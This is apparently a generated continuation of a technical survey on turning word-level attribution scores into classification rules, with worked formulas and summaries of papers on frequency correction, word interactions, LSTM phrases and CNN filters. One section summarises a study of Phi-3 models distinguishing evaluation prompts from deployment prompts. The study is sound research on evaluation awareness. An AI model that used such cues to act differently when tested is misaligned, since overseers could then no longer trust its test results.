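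The next step is to group the queries by the class the classifier predicted, not the correct class. Otherwise, "airport" would count as evidence for the aircraft class, even though it led BERT to misclassify the question about aircraft at Charlotte airport.

Grouping by predicted class has a drawback too, because a word's score within a group cannot show how often the word fails to produce that class. The "number" group contains only queries that the classifier called "number", so it leaves out any query in which "total" occurred and the classifier chose another class. One remedy is to compute the scores for "number" on every query that contains "total", whatever the classifier predicted.

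### Keeping or dropping the sign

Software typically averages the absolute values of the scores, which stops positive and negative scores from cancelling out but drops their sign. *φ-Table* (2025) describes a ranking by size of attribution, without direction or uncertainty, as still the common format for reporting SHAP values over a whole dataset.

Averaging absolute scores discards their sign, which is a serious loss when writing rules. Suppose "year" scores −0.2 in every "number" query that contains it, because it favours the date class. Its average absolute score is 0.2, the same as that of a real trigger that always scores +0.2. Someone reading the ranking could easily write a rule that treats "year" as evidence for "number" when it is evidence against it.

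A signed average can hide a word that matters, because its positive and negative scores cancel. A word that scores +0.3 in half of its queries and −0.3 in the other half averages zero, just like a word that never matters. It is safer to average the positive and negative scores separately, or to report how consistent the sign is. Xie measured sign consistency for the features of a sparse autoencoder by recording the share of examples in which a feature's score had its majority sign.

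The meaning of a negative score also depends on the number of classes. With two classes, a word that counts against one counts in favour of the other, but van der Linden and colleagues point out that with 20 classes, an explanation of the predicted class doesn't show how the word relates to the other 19.

### Correcting for word frequency

Summing a word's scores favors common words, since 10,000 tiny scores can add up to more than 40 large ones. Averaging removes this effect but can give the highest score to a word that occurs only once. *TopEx* (Havaldar, Stein and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each word's summed absolute score by a weight C(w), which is 1 for a plain sum or one divided by the word's number of occurrences for an average.

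Mor and colleagues compared four formulas that use counts instead of sums of scores. They treat an occurrence of a word as important if that word alone is an anchor for the prediction while a language model replaces other words at random. For a word w and class c, let A⁺ be the number of important occurrences in texts that the classifier assigns to c, and A⁻ the number of unimportant ones.

The first formula comes from the inventors of LIME, who used it to choose example texts to show to users:

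G_sq = √A⁺

They took the square root of the summed absolute scores. The root doesn't change the order of the scores, so this ranking is the same as a ranking by A⁺. Mor and colleagues replaced the sum with a count.

The average importance is the share of the word's occurrences that are important:

G_av = A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻)

The entropy-weighted score, which van der Linden and colleagues introduced, reduces the score of words that matter for many classes. It first works out how the word's importance is spread over the classes, and then measures that spread by its entropy H, which is zero if all the importance falls in one class:

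p_c = G_sq(w, c) / Σ_c′ G_sq(w, c′)

H_w = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

G_h = [1 − (H_w − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)] × G_sq

H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. The factor in square brackets is 1 for the most concentrated words and 0 for the most evenly spread.

The probabilistic score, which is Mor and colleagues' own, allows for errors in the anchors. It assumes that an anchor is genuine with probability α. Genuine anchors come from a distribution q of trigger words. Mistaken anchors come from the same background distribution p as all the unimportant words. A word's share of all important occurrences should then be αq + (1 − α)p. Its share of all unimportant occurrences estimates p, and solving for q gives

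G_pr = (1/α) × A⁺/ΣA⁺ − (1/α − 1) × A⁻/ΣA⁻,

where the sums run over all words. The result can be negative, so Mor and colleagues smooth it into a probability in a way that leaves the ranking unchanged.

### A worked example

Suppose that the queries in one class contain only three words worth considering. "The" is important in 100 of its 10,000 occurrences, "total" in 36 of 40 and "charles" in 4 of 4. With α = 0.5, the scores are:

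| Word | Important occurrences | All occurrences | Square root | Average | Probabilistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| total | 36 | 40 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| charles | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The square root ranks "the" first, although it is unimportant in 99% of its occurrences. The average ranks "charles" first based on only four queries. Only the probabilistic score ranks "total" first. There are 140 important occurrences and 9,904 unimportant ones, so "the" scores 2 × 100/140 − 9,900/9,904 = 0.43, "total" scores 2 × 36/140 − 4/9,904 = 0.51, and "charles" scores 2 × 4/140 = 0.06.

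The entropy-weighted score also depends on counts from the other classes. If "the" is equally important in every class, and "total" and "charles" are important only in this one, the three scores are 0, 6 and 2, and "total" ranks first. But if "the" is important only in this class, it keeps its score of 10 and ranks first.

"Total" only narrowly outscores "the" under the probabilistic score. With α = 0.55 the order reverses, and "the" gets 0.48 to 0.47 for "total". The result also depends on the rest of the vocabulary. Unimportant occurrences outnumber important ones here by about 71 to 1, and "the" would overtake "total" if the ratio rose above 77 to 1. In real queries the ratio is likely to be much lower, because a short query often has one or two important words out of nine. "The" would then score poorly, as it should. Still, the sensitivity to α is a good reason to try more than one value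 when using the formula.

A standard alternative is to rank words by the lower end of a confidence interval for the average, which is further below the average for rarer words. With 95% Wilson intervals, a common method for proportions, "the" gets 0.01, "total" 0.77 and "charles" 0.51. This puts "total" clearly first and needs no α, and each word's score doesn't depend on the other words.

### Experiments with the four formulas

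Mor and colleagues tested the formulas on four sets of short texts: tweets about the coronavirus, tweets about the film *The Social Dilemma*, and Amazon reviews of toys and of home goods. The classifiers labelled the tweets by sentiment and the reviews as spam or not spam. Each test set held between 3,000 and 12,500 texts of at most 200 characters. They chose this length limit because each word has less influence in a longer text and they found fewer anchors there. The main results are for DeBERTa, a transformer. Results for BERT and a logistic regression were consistent with them.

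Their measure is the average drop in the probability of a class when the top words for that class are removed. They delete the top word from all texts assigned to the class, then the top two, and so on up to k words:

AOPC = 1/(k + 1) × Σ_{i=1…k} average over texts of [f(text) − f(text without the top i words)],

where f is the probability of the class. A larger value means that the list contains words on which the classifier relies more.

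With lists of up to 20 words, the probabilistic score consistently gave the steepest initial rise, so its first few words mattered most. The average did worst. The square root and entropy-weighted scores did about as well overall as the probabilistic score. Entropy weighting made little difference because most words were anchors for at most one class, so nearly all had very low entropy.

The lists differ more than the measure suggests. For toy reviews classified as genuine, the average gave rare words such as "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". The square root gave "not", "but", "it", "the" and "disappointment". The probabilistic score's list also began with "not" and "but", though it included "broke", "small" and "waste". In the coronavirus tweets, "corona" would make a useless rule because it occurs in so many tweets of every kind. It ranked 15th for positive sentiment under the square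 root and about 750th under the probabilistic score.

Mor and colleagues also wrote short sentences containing the top words and added them to texts of the opposite class. Adding "It is just a small item." to spam reviews of toys reduced the classifier's accuracy by 60%. When "usual" replaced "small", the reduction was 8%. Seven other pairs of sentences gave similar results, with reductions of 32% to 62% for the top words and at most 7% for their replacements. These are good results, although they picked the words and wrote the sentences by hand.

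Anchors are slow to compute. Running the published code on 10,000 texts took almost two days, which better programming cut to a little over an hour. Mor and colleagues then found shortcuts that made the computation up to 30 times faster, with a mild loss of quality. One shortcut keeps a running list of the top words and skips any word that could not make the list even if all its remaining occurrences were important. This alone saved 30% to 40% of the running time, and it would work with other attribution methods. Another cuts the candidate replacements for each hidden word from 500 to 50, which did no harm. They also accepted less certainty about each anchor, since many of the errors average out. The faster versions' lists generally shared around 80% of their words with the full version's.

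Van der Linden and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the older formulas. They used LIME scores from two networks, one that classified 3,000 sentences by sentiment and one that sorted about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Using the square root to choose which words to remove was barely better than choosing at random. The average and the entropy-weighted score were much better, with the average slightly ahead on sentiment and the entropy-weighted score ahead on topics.

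How the two teams removed words probably explains much of the disagreement. Van der Linden and colleagues removed the same number of words from every text, starting with the highest-ranked words in that text, so a rare word could do well by mattering in the one text that contained it. Mor and colleagues removed only the 20 words on a fixed list, so a list of rare words would leave most texts unchanged and could hardly affect the average. This second measure suits rule extraction better, because a rule set is also a short fixed list that has to cover many queries. But it doesn't penalise a list for including "the", so someone still has to read the words.

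### Getting counts from integrated gradients

Thresholded integrated gradients can also supply the counts for these formulas, which were made for anchors. For example, a rule writer could call an occurrence important if its score is positive and makes up at least 20% of F(x) − F(x′). In the earlier example, "how many films", the threshold would be 0.181, so "how" (0.302) and "many" (0.603) would count as important and "films" (0) would not. A relative threshold also makes scores easier to compare across queries, because the size of a raw score depends partly on the number of words in the query and on the output being explained.

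The two kinds of count have slightly different meanings, because an anchor nearly guarantees the prediction by itself, while a word with a high attribution may only contribute to it. In the example, "how" accounts for a third of the total, but a query containing only "how" would have a probability of just 0.27 for "number".

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model!*, made this kind of substitution for a classifier that detects messages written by language models. They counted a word for "AI" if its attribution towards that class was positive and for "human" if it was negative, then applied Mor and colleagues' probabilistic score. A threshold of zero is easy to use, but it includes words whose scores are barely different from noise.

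### Setting a minimum count

A minimum count removes words that occur too rarely to judge. Mor and colleagues dropped words with fewer than five occurrences, mainly to save time, and found that this barely reduced quality. In the worked example, a minimum of five would remove "charles" and leave "total" at the top even when scores are averaged.

However, rare words can be strong triggers, as the actors' names that Eshuijs and colleagues planted in film reviews were, and a cut-off can hide such words. It is therefore better to move rare, high-scoring words to a separate list than to delete them, and to decide later whether they are sound cues.

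Mor and colleagues also removed stop words, very common words such as "the" that they considered uninformative. This is risky for a question classifier because the usual stop-word lists include question words. Correcting for frequency lowers the score of "the" without automatically discarding question words.

Another option is to pool rare words by topic. Havaldar and colleagues add up the scores of the words in each topic, weighting each word by how strongly it belongs to that topic. For example, each of 50 occupations might appear only twice, but occupations as a group would appear 100 times. The result depends on the topics used, though, and a topic's score does not show that all its words have the same effect.

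### Sorting prompts into "evaluation" and "deployment"

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, applied much of this method to language models. They used two versions of Phi-3 as two-class query classifiers, asking them to sort 300 prompts into those from a test ("evaluation") and those from real use ("deployment").

Singh and Chaudhary used integrated gradients, with 50 steps and a baseline of zero embeddings, to explain the difference between the logits for "evaluation" and "deployment". The model's input also included the instructions for sorting the prompt, so they masked these out and kept only the scores of words in the prompt itself. Otherwise, words that appeared in every query could have dominated the totals. They then combined each token's scores over the whole dataset, keeping the sign, and dropped tokens seen fewer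 than three times. Positive scores marked tokens that favoured "evaluation", and negative scores those that favoured "deployment".

In the smaller model, the top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total attribution, compared with about 45% in the larger one. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that the smaller model relied mainly on a prompt's format and the larger one more on its overall context. A short list of words would therefore describe the smaller model better. However, they had another model write the 300 prompts specifically to include unusual formatting and artificial-looking details, which weakens the evidence for the role of format. They also used only a zero baseline, which worked poorly for BERT in Bastings and colleagues' tests.

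### Errors that do not average out

Adding more queries reduces random errors in the scores, but it doesn't remove an attribution method's biases. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) demonstrated this in *Explanation Bias is a Product* by assigning random labels to random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, so that the classifiers had nothing to learn. BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, did no better than chance. Unbiased attribution methods should have given each position the highest score about equally often over 1,000 test sequences.

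This did not happen for any of the six methods. Plain gradients often gave higher scores to the start of the sequence. Integrated gradients gave more even scores across positions, but in ModernBERT it scored full stops higher than commas. Ten training runs with different random starting points produced patterns too strong to be due to chance, though they varied between runs.

The same problem can affect classifiers that work well. Kamp and colleagues trained BERT and ModernBERT to recognise sentences about cause and effect, and both scored above 0.98 out of 1. LIME mostly picked out verbs such as "produce" and "increases" in BERT. In ModernBERT, integrated gradients picked out some suitable verbs but also punctuation and words like "the". An aggregated list cannot show whether such words come from the network or from the attribution method. A useful check is to train a second classifier on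 the same queries with shuffled labels, aggregate its scores in the same way, and treat words that rank at the top of both lists as suspect.

### What an average hides

A word can have the same average score whether it matters moderately in many queries or a great deal in a few. Okeson and colleagues found both kinds of feature in a model that predicted from US census data whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains had an average absolute score of 0.73, against 0.43 for hours worked per week. But capital gains were among the three most important features for only 20% of people, and hours worked for 34%. The researchers showed seven developers several such rankings side by side, and the developers became less sure that they understood the model. Five of them used the disagreements between rankings to decide what to investigate. A rule writer can also choose which words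 to investigate by comparing each word's average score with the share of queries in which it is among the top three.

Averaging can also lose the direction of an effect while preserving its importance. In October 2026, Xie compared SHAP scores for individual sentences with scores averaged over many sentences. The scores were for features of a sparse autoencoder rather than words, and they explained two small sentiment classifiers that used those features, a linear model and a neural network. For each of 100 sentences, Xie switched off features that had a high score of either kind and measured how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The table shows how well each kind of score correlated with the size and direction of these changes.

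| Test | Linear: sentence's own scores | Linear: averaged scores | Neural: sentence's own scores | Neural: averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, all features tested | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.345 | −0.223 |
| Size, active features only | 0.202 | 0.285 | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Direction, all features tested | 0.135 | −0.158 | 0.102 | −0.239 |
| Direction, active features only | 0.144 | −0.311 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

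Among features active in a given sentence, the averaged scores predicted the size of an effect at least as well as the sentence's own scores. They did clearly better for the neural classifier, while the difference for the linear one was not statistically significant. The sentence's own scores seem much better when inactive features are included, because many features with high averages were inactive in a given sentence. Switching off an inactive feature has no effect, just as deleting "total" from a query that doesn't contain it changes nothing.

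Even with this control, the averaged scores were worse than the sentence's own scores at indicating the direction of an effect. The averaged scores had negative correlations, so they tended to give the wrong direction. The sentence's own scores were only slightly informative, with correlations of 0.144 or less, perhaps partly because they explained the small classifiers and not GPT-2's own output. If the same holds for words, an aggregated list is a reasonable guide to which words deserve attention, but a rule writer should check the direction of their effects in individual queries.

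Averaging within smaller groups preserves some of the context. Yuan and colleagues grouped customers' messages from hotel and travel booking conversations by dialogue act (what the speaker is doing, such as stating a preference for a hotel's location). They aggregated the attributions separately for each act and compared the resulting word lists with one global list. Removing the top words on the separate lists reduced the class's probability more than removing those on the global list, in every combination of dataset, class and aggregation formula (p < 0.05). When customers stated their travel needs, "any options?" suggested that a language model had written the message, while "my wife" suggested a person.

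Part of this advantage may arise because a list made for one dialogue act contains more words that occur in messages of that kind, which is still useful for rules. For questions, one could similarly aggregate scores separately for queries that begin with "how", "which" or "did", so that a word like "number" can have a different score in each group.

Ebert and colleagues represented each text by the scores of its five highest-scoring tokens and used an algorithm to group texts with similar scores. They sorted 2,500 film reviews that BERT had classified as negative into five clusters. Words such as "terrible" and "boring" dominated four of them. In the fifth, which held 5% of the reviews, the top tokens were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". These reviews contained ratings such as "3/10", which revealed their sentiment.

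In that cluster, 98% of the reviews contained a numerical rating, but the cluster included only half of the 245 reviews that had one. Clustering by the association between words and classes, without attributions, did not find the pattern, because "3" on its own occurs in both positive and negative reviews. Ebert and colleagues used the length of the gradient as the score, and integrated gradients did poorly at the same task. Each token in "3/10" is weak evidence by itself, and only the clusters showed that the classifier gave them high scores together.

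## From single words to phrases and conditions

A list of high-scoring words doesn't show how the words combine. If "how" and "many" both rank near the top for the class "number", the classifier may predict "number" only when both words appear, predict it when either appears, or count each word as partial evidence. A rule writer has to know which, because the three possibilities can give different predictions for "how did the team finish?" Attributions from queries that contain both words may not be enough to distinguish them.

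### Three classifiers with identical scores

Let x be 1 if a query contains "how" and 0 if it does not, and let y do the same for "many". Here are three simple classifiers, where F is the output for "number":

- AND: F = xy
- OR: F = x + y − xy
- Average: F = (x + y)/2

Each outputs 0 for a query with neither word and 1 for a query with both. On the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the query (1, 1), x and y both equal α. The score of "how" is the gradient with respect to x, averaged along that line:

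- AND: the gradient is y, so the score is ∫₀¹ α dα = 0.5.
- OR: the gradient is 1 − y, so the score is ∫₀¹ (1 − α) dα = 0.5.
- Average: the gradient is always 0.5, and so is the score.

"Many" also gets 0.5 each time, because swapping the two words leaves all three formulas unchanged.

A query with only "how" distinguishes the classifiers. Here y stays at 0 along the whole line, so the gradients and the scores are both 0, 1 and 0.5.

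| Classifier | Scores with both words | Score of "how" alone | What the rule should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | "How many" means number |
| OR | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | "How" means number, and so does "many" |
| Average | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | Either word is half the evidence, so the rest of the query matters |

If x and y record whether "how" and "many" are present (1) or absent (0), any function of them has the form F = c + ax + by + dxy, where d is the interaction. Integrated gradients splits the product term xy equally between its two variables, as *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) derives. "How" gets a + d/2 and "many" gets b + d/2, and these two scores cannot determine a, b and d. Shapley values don't help, since they also divide an interaction's effect equally among its members, a result that *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR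 Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) traces to the economist John Harsanyi. With nine words, there are 511 numbers to determine and only nine scores.

Two functions can also encode the same rule and get different scores. The functions xy and x²y are equal whenever both variables are 0 or 1, but integrated gradients gives x, the variable for "how", half of the credit in xy and two thirds in x²y. The two functions differ only at points between the baseline and the query, where no real query lies.

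Leaving out one word at a time works better here, because leaving out "many" means running the classifier on "how" alone. Removing either word lowers the output by 1 under AND, by 0 under OR and by 0.5 under the average. If the drops for two words add up to much more than the drop from removing both, the classifier probably needs both words. If they add up to much less, either one is probably enough.

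Attributions can even miss a pair of words completely. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a network that computes exclusive or, with a high output when exactly one of two features is present. If the network is written as F = x + y − 2xy, its gradient for each feature at the point (α, α) is 1 − 2α, which averages to zero along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Both words therefore get a score of 0, as they would in an empty query, although either one alone would raise the output to 1.

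### Choosing queries that separate the rules

A sample therefore needs queries in which each word appears without the other, and it helps to average the scores from those queries separately. Suppose that 90% of the queries with "how" also contain "many". The mean score of "how" over all of them is 0.45 under AND, 0.55 under OR and 0.5 under the average, and these values are too close to tell apart in noisy data. Over the remaining 10%, the mean is 0 under AND, 1 under OR and 0.5 under the average.

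If the classifier needs both "how" and "many" to predict "number" (an AND condition), it assigns queries with "how" but not "many" to another class. Those queries are therefore missing from the "number" group, and their scores for "number" have to be computed separately.

"How old is the bridge?" may get the class "number" because of "old" rather than "how", so it helps to compare several kinds of query, such as those with "how long", "how far" and "how did". If no query in the log contains "many" without "how", the scores can't show whether "many" is enough by itself, so the narrower rule, "how many", is safer.

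### Measuring an interaction

With only two words, the interaction takes four runs of the classifier to measure:

d = F(how, many) − F(how) − F(many) + F(neither)

This gives 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the average. For larger groups, the same calculation adds and subtracts the outputs for every subset of the group. Computing exact Shapley values for a nine-token query already requires running the classifier on all 512 subsets of its tokens, and those outputs are enough to calculate every interaction in the query.

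That produces 502 interactions of two or more tokens, but most should be negligible. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) divides a model's behaviour into AND interactions, whose words have an effect only together, and OR interactions, whose words can substitute for one another. In language models ranging from RoBERTa to the more recent Qwen3-8B, a small number of interactions accounted for most of the output. A rule writer can therefore rank the interactions by size and read only the largest.

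Janizek and colleagues measure interactions between pairs with gradients instead. Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients to its own scores, to find how much word j contributes to the score of word i:

Γ_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ

The second derivative is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the average. Because αβ integrates to one quarter, the results are 0.25, −0.25 and 0. The signs are right, but the sizes need careful interpretation. Under AND, the method also assigns each word a separate effect of 0.25, even though neither word has any effect alone.

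Janizek and colleagues applied the method to the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, classified the sentence as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad". Separate word scores could not have shown that only the transformer had learned the negation.

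Integrated Hessians would find no interactions in an unmodified network of Kim's design, because the function that turns negative values into zero has a second derivative of zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues replace that function with a smooth approximation, which needs no retraining. The method is more useful when there are many features. They estimated that a sampled version of Shapley interactions would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each. Other methods were faster with few features, so the direct calculation is simpler for a short query.

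Long prompts have too many subsets of words to test them all, since the number doubles with each word. *SPEX* (2025) introduced a shortcut that searches for a small number of strong interactions. Its example is the pair "never" and "fails", which methods that score single words misrepresent by giving both words positive scores. Aggregating those scores could produce the rule "fails means positive".

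*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold. The method masks random sets of words, records the model's outputs, fits decision trees to them and reads the interactions off the trees. This works because strong interactions among several words usually come with strong effects among smaller sets of the same words. Exclusive or is an exception, so the trees might miss it. On four datasets, including film reviews of 256 to 512 words classified by DistilBERT, the results matched the models' outputs about 15% to 25% better than single-word scores did. At the highest setting tested, a 40-word prompt would need about 1,700 runs, compared with more than a trillion to test every subset of its words.

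### A phrase search for LSTMs

Interactions show which words belong together in one query, but a rule needs a phrase that works across many queries. In *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, Murdoch and Szlam (2017) searched for such phrases in LSTMs.

An LSTM updates an internal memory c after each word. After the last word, T, the score of class i is exp(W_i(o_T ⊙ tanh(c_T))). Here W_i is the class's weights, o_T controls how much of each part of the memory the network uses, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. Murdoch and Szlam split this score into one factor per word:

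β_{i,j} = exp(W_i(o_T ⊙ (tanh(c_j) − tanh(c_{j−1}))))

Each factor reflects how reading word j changes the memory. Multiplying the factors cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the score of class i. A factor of 1 leaves that score unchanged, and a factor of 2 doubles it.

These factors don't account for an LSTM's ability to erase parts of its memory later in the text. Murdoch and Szlam therefore made a second version that reduces a word's contribution by however much the network later forgets. It produced fewer false positives, especially in long reviews.

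The score of a phrase with two classes is

S_1 = (average of the product of β_1 over the phrase's words) / (average of the product of β_2 over the phrase's words),

where both averages run over all occurrences of the phrase. S_2 is 1/S_1, and the phrase belongs to whichever class has the larger score. For an invented example, suppose "how many" occurs twice. The products are 3 and 5 for "number", and 0.4 and 0.6 for "date". The averages are 4 and 0.5, so the phrase scores 8 for "number". With more than two classes, one could compare "number" with whichever other class has the highest average.

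Scoring every possible phrase would take too long, so Murdoch and Szlam first collected runs of consecutive words in which each word raised a class's score by more than 10% (a factor above 1.1). They scored only these runs and kept phrases of one to five words. The table shows some of the highest-ranking phrases from two sets of reviews and a dataset of questions about films. For the questions, the network looked for the answer in a Wikipedia article, and ENT stands for any name that could be the answer.

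| Task | Phrases |
|---|---|
| Restaurant and business reviews, positive | "hidden gem", "highly recommended!", "great food and great service." |
| Restaurant and business reviews, negative | "won't be back", "not worth the money", "worst customer service ever" |
| Film reviews, positive | "surprisingly funny", "is a real charmer", "journey of the heart" |
| Film reviews, negative | "fart jokes", "never catches fire", "tries too hard to be" |
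| Finding a film's writer | "written by ENT", "film adapted from ENT" |
| Finding a film's actors | "that stars ENT", "starring Ben Affleck" |

Many of these phrases would be hard to recover from word scores. "Catches" and "fire" are not negative words, and "back" means little without "won't". A list of rules made from such phrases kept much of the LSTM's accuracy. However, "starring Ben Affleck" is needlessly specific, since "starring ENT" would cover it.

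The phrase score, like a plain average of word scores, favours rare phrases. It also favours longer phrases because it multiplies the factors. A minimum count would help with both problems.

The search could also miss part of a phrase, because an LSTM reads from left to right. If a prediction of "number" depends on both "how" and "many", the network's memory may barely favour "number" until it reaches "many". "How" would then have a factor close to 1 and fall below the threshold, and the search would return only "many" as the candidate. Comparing the score of "many" after "how" with its score elsewhere would reveal the mistake.

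Words outside a phrase can also reverse its meaning. Murdoch and Szlam found "gets the job done", which counted as positive, in a negative review that went on to call the film "a sleepy afternoon rental". "Mess" counted as negative, but one enthusiastic critic called a film a gorgeous, mind-blowing mess. Classifying by these phrases got both reviews wrong, although the LSTM classified them correctly.

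### Phrase detectors in a convolutional network

In a network of Kim's design, each filter scores short phrases, so one can read the phrases directly from the filters. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) did this for networks that classified reviews as positive or negative. The networks had 10 or 50 filters, which covered two, three or four words.

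A filter scores a phrase by adding one score for each word position, or slot. In "poorly designed junk", one filter gave "poorly" 5.47, "designed" 0.97 and "junk" 0.87, for a total of 7.31. These slot scores are exact because the filter itself adds them. Whether the words must occur together depends on the threshold the total has to reach before it affects the prediction. If "how" scores 2 and "many" scores 3, a threshold of 4 requires both words, but either word alone meets a threshold of 1.5.

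The network keeps the highest-scoring phrase for each filter, even when nothing in the text fits the filter well. Jacovi and colleagues call a phrase deliberate if it was kept because its score is high, and accidental if it was kept only because the other phrases scored even lower. A list of all the kept phrases would mix the two kinds.

To separate them, Jacovi and colleagues looked for a threshold for each filter:

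1. They assigned the filter to the class for which it has the largest weight in the last layer.
2. They ran the network on many texts, and recorded the filter's highest score in each text and whether the network predicted the filter's class.
3. For a given threshold, they calculated purity, the share of texts scoring at or above it for which the network predicted the filter's class.
4. They chose the lowest threshold with a purity of at least 0.75.

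Purity is the precision of the rule "if this filter's score reaches the threshold, the network outputs this class". On film reviews, setting all scores below the thresholds to zero removed about 44% of the surviving phrases and slightly raised accuracy, so those phrases evidently contributed little or nothing useful. One filter lost 99.99% of its scores, so the network hardly needed it.

The purity threshold of 0.75 suits two balanced classes, where a useless filter would have a purity of about 0.5. With 50 question classes, the same purity would be much harder to reach. Purity also falls as the number of filters grows, because each filter has less influence on the prediction. Jacovi and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold separately for each network and dataset.

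A filter's highest-scoring words can be misleading even after this cleaning. The best words for each slot of the filter above form "poorly displaying landfill", which scores 10.28 in total but is not a phrase anyone writes. On average, the best phrases that occurred in the texts scored 30% below the best possible combinations. Some words score high in a slot only because they rarely or never appear there next to other high-scoring words, so training did not lower their scores. Rules should therefore come from phrases in real texts.

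A single filter can correspond to more than one rule. Jacovi and colleagues grouped each filter's deliberate phrases by their slot scores. In one filter for positive business reviews, 83% of the phrases resembled "am so grateful", with most of the score on the last word. The other 17% began with "go wrong", with most of the score on those two words. "Go wrong" counts as positive because reviewers nearly always write "can't go wrong" or "won't go wrong". The rule should include the negation, although the filter's three-word window may not contain it.

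Filters can also rule phrases out. Jacovi and colleagues took high-scoring phrases and searched for low-scoring ones that differed by a single word. These come from a filter trained on reviews of electronics:

| Phrase | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is extremely useful | 2.30 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 9.50 |
| is only useful | 2.30 | −2.82 | 3.96 | 3.44 |
| is not useful | 2.30 | −3.40 | 3.96 | 2.86 |
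| is extremely limited | 2.30 | 3.24 | −2.80 | 2.74 |

Only the first phrase passes the threshold. The filter's rule is roughly "a positive word, unless 'not' or 'only' comes before it". Its highest-scoring phrases would show the positive words but not the exception, which appears only in phrases the filter rejects.

### Scoring groups of words directly

Transformers have no filters with slots to read, so researchers have extended attribution from single words to groups. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, point out that removing a phrase from one sentence measures its effect only in that sentence. Their method, Sampling and Occlusion, replaces the neighbouring words as well. A language model generates alternative neighbours, and the phrase's score is the average fall in the output when padding replaces the phrase:

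φ(p) = (1/K) × Σ_{k=1…K} [F(neighbours k with p) − F(neighbours k without p)]

They used K = 20 samples and replaced ten neighbouring words. Ten words is most or all of the rest of a short query, so the result approaches the phrase's average effect over many queries, which is the quantity needed for a rule. Subtracting the scores of the separate words from the phrase's score gives the interaction between the words.

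For "how many", this difference should again be 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the average. However, the language model can distort it by restoring the missing word. Suppose the model generates "many" after "how" with probability p, and "how" before "many" with probability q. Under AND, the separate words then score p and q, so the difference falls to 1 − p − q. In questions, "how" comes before "many" so often that q could be close to 1, which could make the interaction zero or negative. It would be better to stop the language model from generating the other word of the pair.

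Jin and colleagues compared phrase scores with people's ratings of the same phrases in film reviews. For BERT, the correlation was 0.66 for Sampling and Occlusion, 0.60 for a method based on integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.41 for removing the phrase without changing its neighbours. For an LSTM, the first two methods were closer, at 0.56 and 0.54. These comparisons test whether the scores are plausible to people, not whether they are faithful to the model. A related method from the same paper extracted a usable rule from an LSTM that identifies family relations. The rule is that "a sister", followed by a comma and a person's name, indicates siblings.

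Each phrase takes 40 runs, and a nine-word query has 45 phrases of consecutive words, so testing them all takes 1,800 runs. Testing every subset of the query's words would take only 512 runs and would also cover words that are not next to each other, but the result would depend more on one query's wording.

Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, offer a much cheaper method. It divides a sentence into nested phrases with a parse tree, and needs no more gradient calculations than ordinary integrated gradients. For a group S, it follows the gradient in the direction that moves all the group's words together. That works out as

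IDG(S) = (sum of the integrated gradients of the group's members) / (length of the group's step from the baseline to the input).

Sikdar and colleagues take the absolute values and scale them to add up to 1 over all groups. The value of a phrase is the sum of these shares for the phrase and every group inside it.

This makes sentences easier to read but adds no information about interactions. For "how many", the separate words have 0.5 each and the pair has 1/√2 = 0.71. After scaling, the shares are 0.29, 0.29 and 0.41 (they add up to 1 before rounding). The shares are the same for AND, OR and the average because the formula's inputs are the same in all three cases. The method also assumes that a group of words is never worth less than the sum of its parts, which rules out the redundancy in OR. Sikdar and colleagues argue for the method mainly from axioms and examples, and avoid numerical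 tests because most of them run the classifier on unnatural inputs.

| Method | AND | OR | Average | Cost for a nine-word query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 1 | −1 | 0 | Four runs per pair, or 512 for all groups |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | Second derivatives at many points |
| Sampling and Occlusion, if the other word stays out | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1,800 runs for all 45 phrases |
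| Integrated Directional Gradients | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | Same gradients as integrated gradients |

*Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) assigns a score to a logical formula over the input words. A rule writer could use it to test "how and many" or "how and not did" directly, but someone has to think of the formula first.

### Rules inside a transformer

All these methods infer rules from outputs or gradients. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) read them from a network's weights instead. They described the features that sparse autoencoders found in the attention head outputs of GPT-2 small, an early language model. These features are internal signals rather than classes, but a query classifier built on a transformer also uses attention.

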